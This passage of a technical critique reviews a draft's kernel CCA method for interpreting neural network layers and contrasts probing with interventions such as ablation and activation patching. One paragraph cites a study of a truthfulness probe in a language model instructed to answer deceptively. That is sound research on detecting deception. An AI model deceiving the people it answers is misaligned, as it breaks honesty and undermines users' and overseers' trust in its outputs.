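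Setting A to zero would make the output zero, while setting B to zero would not change it. No calculation on the samples can reveal this difference, because a second network that outputs B instead of A would produce the same samples, and therefore the same Gram matrices, spectra and routing matrix. An intervention that sets the activations to (1, −1) does distinguish the two networks, since the first then outputs 1 and the second outputs −1.

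The difference matters when the data change. If every wolf in a set of photographs stands in snow, network A may detect the wolf and network B the snow. The two networks then agree on every photograph in the set but disagree about a wolf on grass.

Renshaw-Whitman writes that the routing matrix distinguishes features that are merely present from "functionally relevant" ones, and takes a negligible routing weight to mean that the network does not use the feature. The coinciding features are a counterexample to the first claim, and the earlier layer with four inputs is one to the second. That layer's units compute x₁ and x₁x₂, and the network outputs their product, x₂. The score x₁ is uncorrelated with the output, so an encoder mode equal to x₁ has a routing weight of zero. Yet setting the first unit to zero makes the output zero for every input.

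Probing has the same well-known problem. A probe is a simple model trained to predict some property from a network's activations. If Y is a single numerical property with a linear kernel, regularised kernel CCA finds the same function of H, up to scale, as kernel ridge regression, a common kind of probe. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers then test by intervening on the network. Researchers can remove part of the activations (ablation) or replace part of them with activations from another input (activation patching), then run the rest of the network as usual.

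In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) ran the experiment closest to the independent case. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one recurrent encoder with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the encoder had trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. When encoders of this type started from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

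In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed information about a grammatical property from the final representations of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe to predict the property, projected out the directions the probe used, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table shows results for three of their six properties, in percent.

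| Property | Commonest label | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 31.8 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 86.1 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The probe found phrase starts easily, but removing them did no harm. With the target word masked, as it usually is in BERT's training, removing phrase starts lowered the score by 0.8 points, and removing random directions lowered it by 0.3. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use this information in earlier layers. Their method removes only linearly decodable information, so phrase starts may also have remained encoded nonlinearly.

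Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a similar but less clear-cut separation in a larger model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, they examined a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B, a language model they had instructed to answer deceptively. They described the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Of the 16 directions most aligned with the probe, only two were among the 16 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing directions that ranked high on both lists changed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing directions that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. When they chose the directions on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the contrast shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%.

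Information can also be available even when a model fails to use it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a task on which a linear probe of the final layer found the correct answer in 73.9% of the trials the model got wrong, 37 times the chance rate.

A weak reading does not prove that a network ignores the information, either. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count up to ten objects in an image. In the final layers, a linear probe read the total count from a single object's patch with over 90% accuracy, but patching those activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate, yet copying one object's activations from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. The pattern held across 20 image pairs.

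Interventions can mislead as well. If a network outputs A but switches to an identical B whenever A is missing, removing either one alone doesn't change the output. Sharkey and colleagues list such backup behaviour among the unsolved problems in tracing a network's computations. Patching also creates combinations of activations that may never occur in practice, such as (1, −1) in the example above. These combinations allow patching to distinguish the two networks, but the effects it reveals need not occur on ordinary inputs.

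### From a mode to a concept

A mode need not correspond to a human concept, even when its highest-scoring examples suggest a name for it. Kernel CCA selects functions for high correlation and requires them to be uncorrelated with each other over the dataset, while human concepts are often correlated.

Suppose a layer holds two concepts, a text's formality (A) and its sentence length (B), each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.6. Y consists of one human rating of each concept, with independent errors of variance 0.4. With linear kernels, the first decoder mode is A + B, with a canonical correlation of 0.89, and the second is A − B, with 0.71. Neither mode is formality or sentence length alone. In a dataset where the concepts have a correlation of −0.6, the order of the modes reverses, although the network is the same. If the concepts are uncorrelated, both canonical correlations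 are 0.85 and any rotation of the two modes is equally valid.

With a linear kernel, there may also be too few modes for each feature to have its own, because a layer cannot have more modes than units. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Sharkey and colleagues discuss, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions as long as only a few are active at a time. They give this as a key reason researchers have moved from dimensionality reduction to sparse autoencoders. A Gaussian kernel removes the limit on the number of modes, but the modes must still be uncorrelated, and nothing makes them sparse.

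Renshaw-Whitman suggests connecting the two approaches by taking the dot product of each autoencoder direction with each mode, which would give every direction a "routing profile". Tiwari and colleagues tested essentially this score, with their probe in place of a mode. Removing the 16 directions with the largest dot products changed 6.1% of the answers. Removing directions selected by a score that also accounted for how active each one was on the data changed 17.6%. A routing profile built from dot products alone would probably have the same weakness.

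Sometimes a statistically derived direction matches a concept. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that adding a direction found by principal component analysis reliably changed the language in which several models wrote. The best layer for adding it varied with the model and the language pair, and removing the direction did not completely erase language identity. The evidence for the match is the effect of the intervention, and linear modes can be tested in the same way.

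The strength of a mode also depends on the dataset. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained transformers to combine the results of several noisy studies and probed them for the total statistical weight of the evidence. When the data changed, the share of variance that the probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40, and the most that any method could have explained from the full input fell from 0.82 to 0.47. Garg therefore rescales the score so that 0 is what simple inputs alone can predict and 1 is this upper limit. On that scale the score rose from 0.78 to 0.82. For a single numerical target with a linear kernel, the upper limit is the square of the exact canonical correlation between the input X and the target. A drop in a decoder correlation is therefore weak evidence of a worse representation without the corresponding correlation for the input.

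### From a nonlinear gap to a nonlinear feature

Renshaw-Whitman's test for nonlinear features looks for a gap between the linear and Gaussian correlations. It already failed on the encoder side for a layer that copies its input. The test makes more sense when Y is a chosen property, but the gap still describes only what an outside reader could extract from the layer.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the reader part of the definition. Let V be the set of prediction rules that the reader can apply, and let L(Y | H) be the lowest average value of −log p(Y | H) that any rule in V achieves. The usable information from H to Y is

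I_V(H → Y) = L(Y) − L(Y | H),

where L(Y) is the same quantity for a reader who does not see H. If V contains every rule, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with Gaussian errors of fixed size, it is proportional to the share of variance that linear regression explains. An encrypted message has high mutual information with its plain text but almost no usable information for a reader without the means to decrypt it. Replacing a linear kernel with a Gaussian one enlarges V. The gap measures what the larger V is worth to the reader, and the network's later layers may apply neither set of rules.

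For example, let A and B be independent random signs, and let the network output A. No part of the network computes the product Y = AB, but the correlation between H = (A, B) and Y is 1 with a Gaussian kernel on H and 0 with a linear kernel.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that, in a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, nonlinear probes recovered the board state from the activations while linear probes did poorly. This suggested that the network stored the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, compared two ways of labelling the squares. With the labels black, white and empty, a linear probe at one of the later layers classified 74.8% of squares correctly, and a nonlinear probe classified 98.7% correctly. A linear probe at the same layer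 reached 99.6% when the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player to move.

The reason is the same as in the example with AB. The colour of an occupied square is the product of two signs, one for whether the disc belongs to the player to move and one for which colour is moving. The earlier gap came from the researchers' choice of labels. Nanda and colleagues confirmed their reading by intervening on 1,000 positions. When they added the linear direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, the network predicted the legal moves for the edited board with 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. The earlier nonlinear method, which adjusted the activations in repeated gradient steps, gave 0.12 errors. The linear method is also simpler to apply, because a linear function defines a direction to add, while many different changes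 to the activations can raise a nonlinear score.

The gap can also have the wrong sign. Renshaw-Whitman's proof that a larger function space cannot lower the correlations leaves out regularisation, although the draft's algorithm includes it. The proof also assumes that the Gaussian RKHS contains the linear functions, which is false because every function in a Gaussian RKHS is bounded by its norm, while linear functions are unbounded. This does not matter for exact correlations, because Gaussian functions can approximate linear ones. But the approximations have different norms from the linear functions, so the same ε penalises them differently.

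The table shows the effect for a single unit that takes two values with equal probability, with Y equal to the unit's activation. The relation is perfectly linear and every exact correlation is 1. The values are computed with a penalty of ε = 0.01 on H and none on Y.

| Activations | Bandwidth σ | Linear kernel | Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.989 |
| 1 and −1 | 5 | 0.995 | 0.891 |
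| 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.707 | 0.989 |

In the first two rows, the larger function space has the lower correlation. In the last row, the test would indicate a large nonlinear component in a relation that has none. Comparing ordinary correlations on held-out data, with ε tuned separately for each kernel, avoids most of this distortion.

Finding nonlinear features and then intervening on them can test a claim about mechanism only if the features' flexibility is limited. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a test in which researchers map the activations through an invertible function, replace the part that should correspond to one variable of a proposed algorithm, map back, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. They prove that, under fairly weak conditions, an arbitrarily flexible map can make any network match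 any algorithm. In their experiments, the test reached 100% agreement on language models with random weights, which could not do the task. They also found that the longer a model had trained, the simpler the map could be, so the map's complexity may be informative. These results are a reason to report the kernel CCA bandwidth and penalty with any claim about a nonlinear mode, and to run the same analysis on an untrained network.

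### Screening layers and showing absence

A team in a MATS research sprint made an early attempt to compare networks by the information in their layers. They trained 20 small networks to return the first bit of a five-bit string and 20 to return an arbitrary but fixed bit for each string, which requires memorisation. For each pair of layers, they divided the mutual information by the joint entropy, which gives 1 when each layer determines the other. They expected the memorising networks' layers to be more alike in information content, but the graphs were too messy to tell. The team acknowledged that they might have applied the measure badly, and moved on to comparing which inputs activate which neurons.

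The design was unlikely to give a clear result. Any layer that gives each of the 32 five-bit strings distinct activations holds exactly 5 bits, and any two such layers score 1 whatever their networks compute.

The case for dependence measures is stronger when they find no dependence. Xu and colleagues prove that if H is independent of some property Z, the usable information is zero for every reader. No later layer that receives only H can then recover Z. Elazar and colleagues similarly argue that information a probe cannot find at all is not there for the model to use. A linear probe justifies this conclusion only for linear readers, whereas a kernel measure with characteristic kernels covers nonlinear ones too. This is an advantage when checking that a layer has lost a sensitive attribute.

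The conclusion has three limits. First, a finite sample can show only that any dependence is too weak or too intricate for the test to detect. Researchers can roughly estimate the test's sensitivity by adding an artificial signal of known strength to the activations and checking whether the test detects it. Second, the test has to cover everything that the later layers receive. In the example with two signs, A and B are each independent of AB, so testing one unit at a time would miss AB even though the pair determines it. Huang and Chang probed one patch at a time, which may partly explain why the count was hard to read in the middle layers. Third, Z can affect the activations even when it is independent of them. If a layer outputs only the product of two independent random signs in the input, its activation is independent of each sign, but flipping either sign changes the activation.

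Screening also takes little compute. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) describes two usual ways to choose a layer to probe. Researchers can follow a rule of thumb such as "try the middle layers", which takes no compute but doesn't account for the property they want, or they can train probes for that property at every layer, which takes a lot. With kernel methods, the most compute-intensive step is the eigendecomposition of a layer's Gram matrix, which does not depend on the label. Each further numerical property then needs only about N² operations, so an analyst can test hundreds of properties per layer with little extra compute and run interventions only on the layers that pass.

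Probing narrows the search for a causal layer more in some cases than in others. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe using all the activations of Chameleon-7B, a text-and-image model, had perfect accuracy at each of its 32 layers, although interventions located the causal effect at layer 5. A probe using only a single direction was informative from layer 0 to layer 15, which still left 16 layers to test by intervention.
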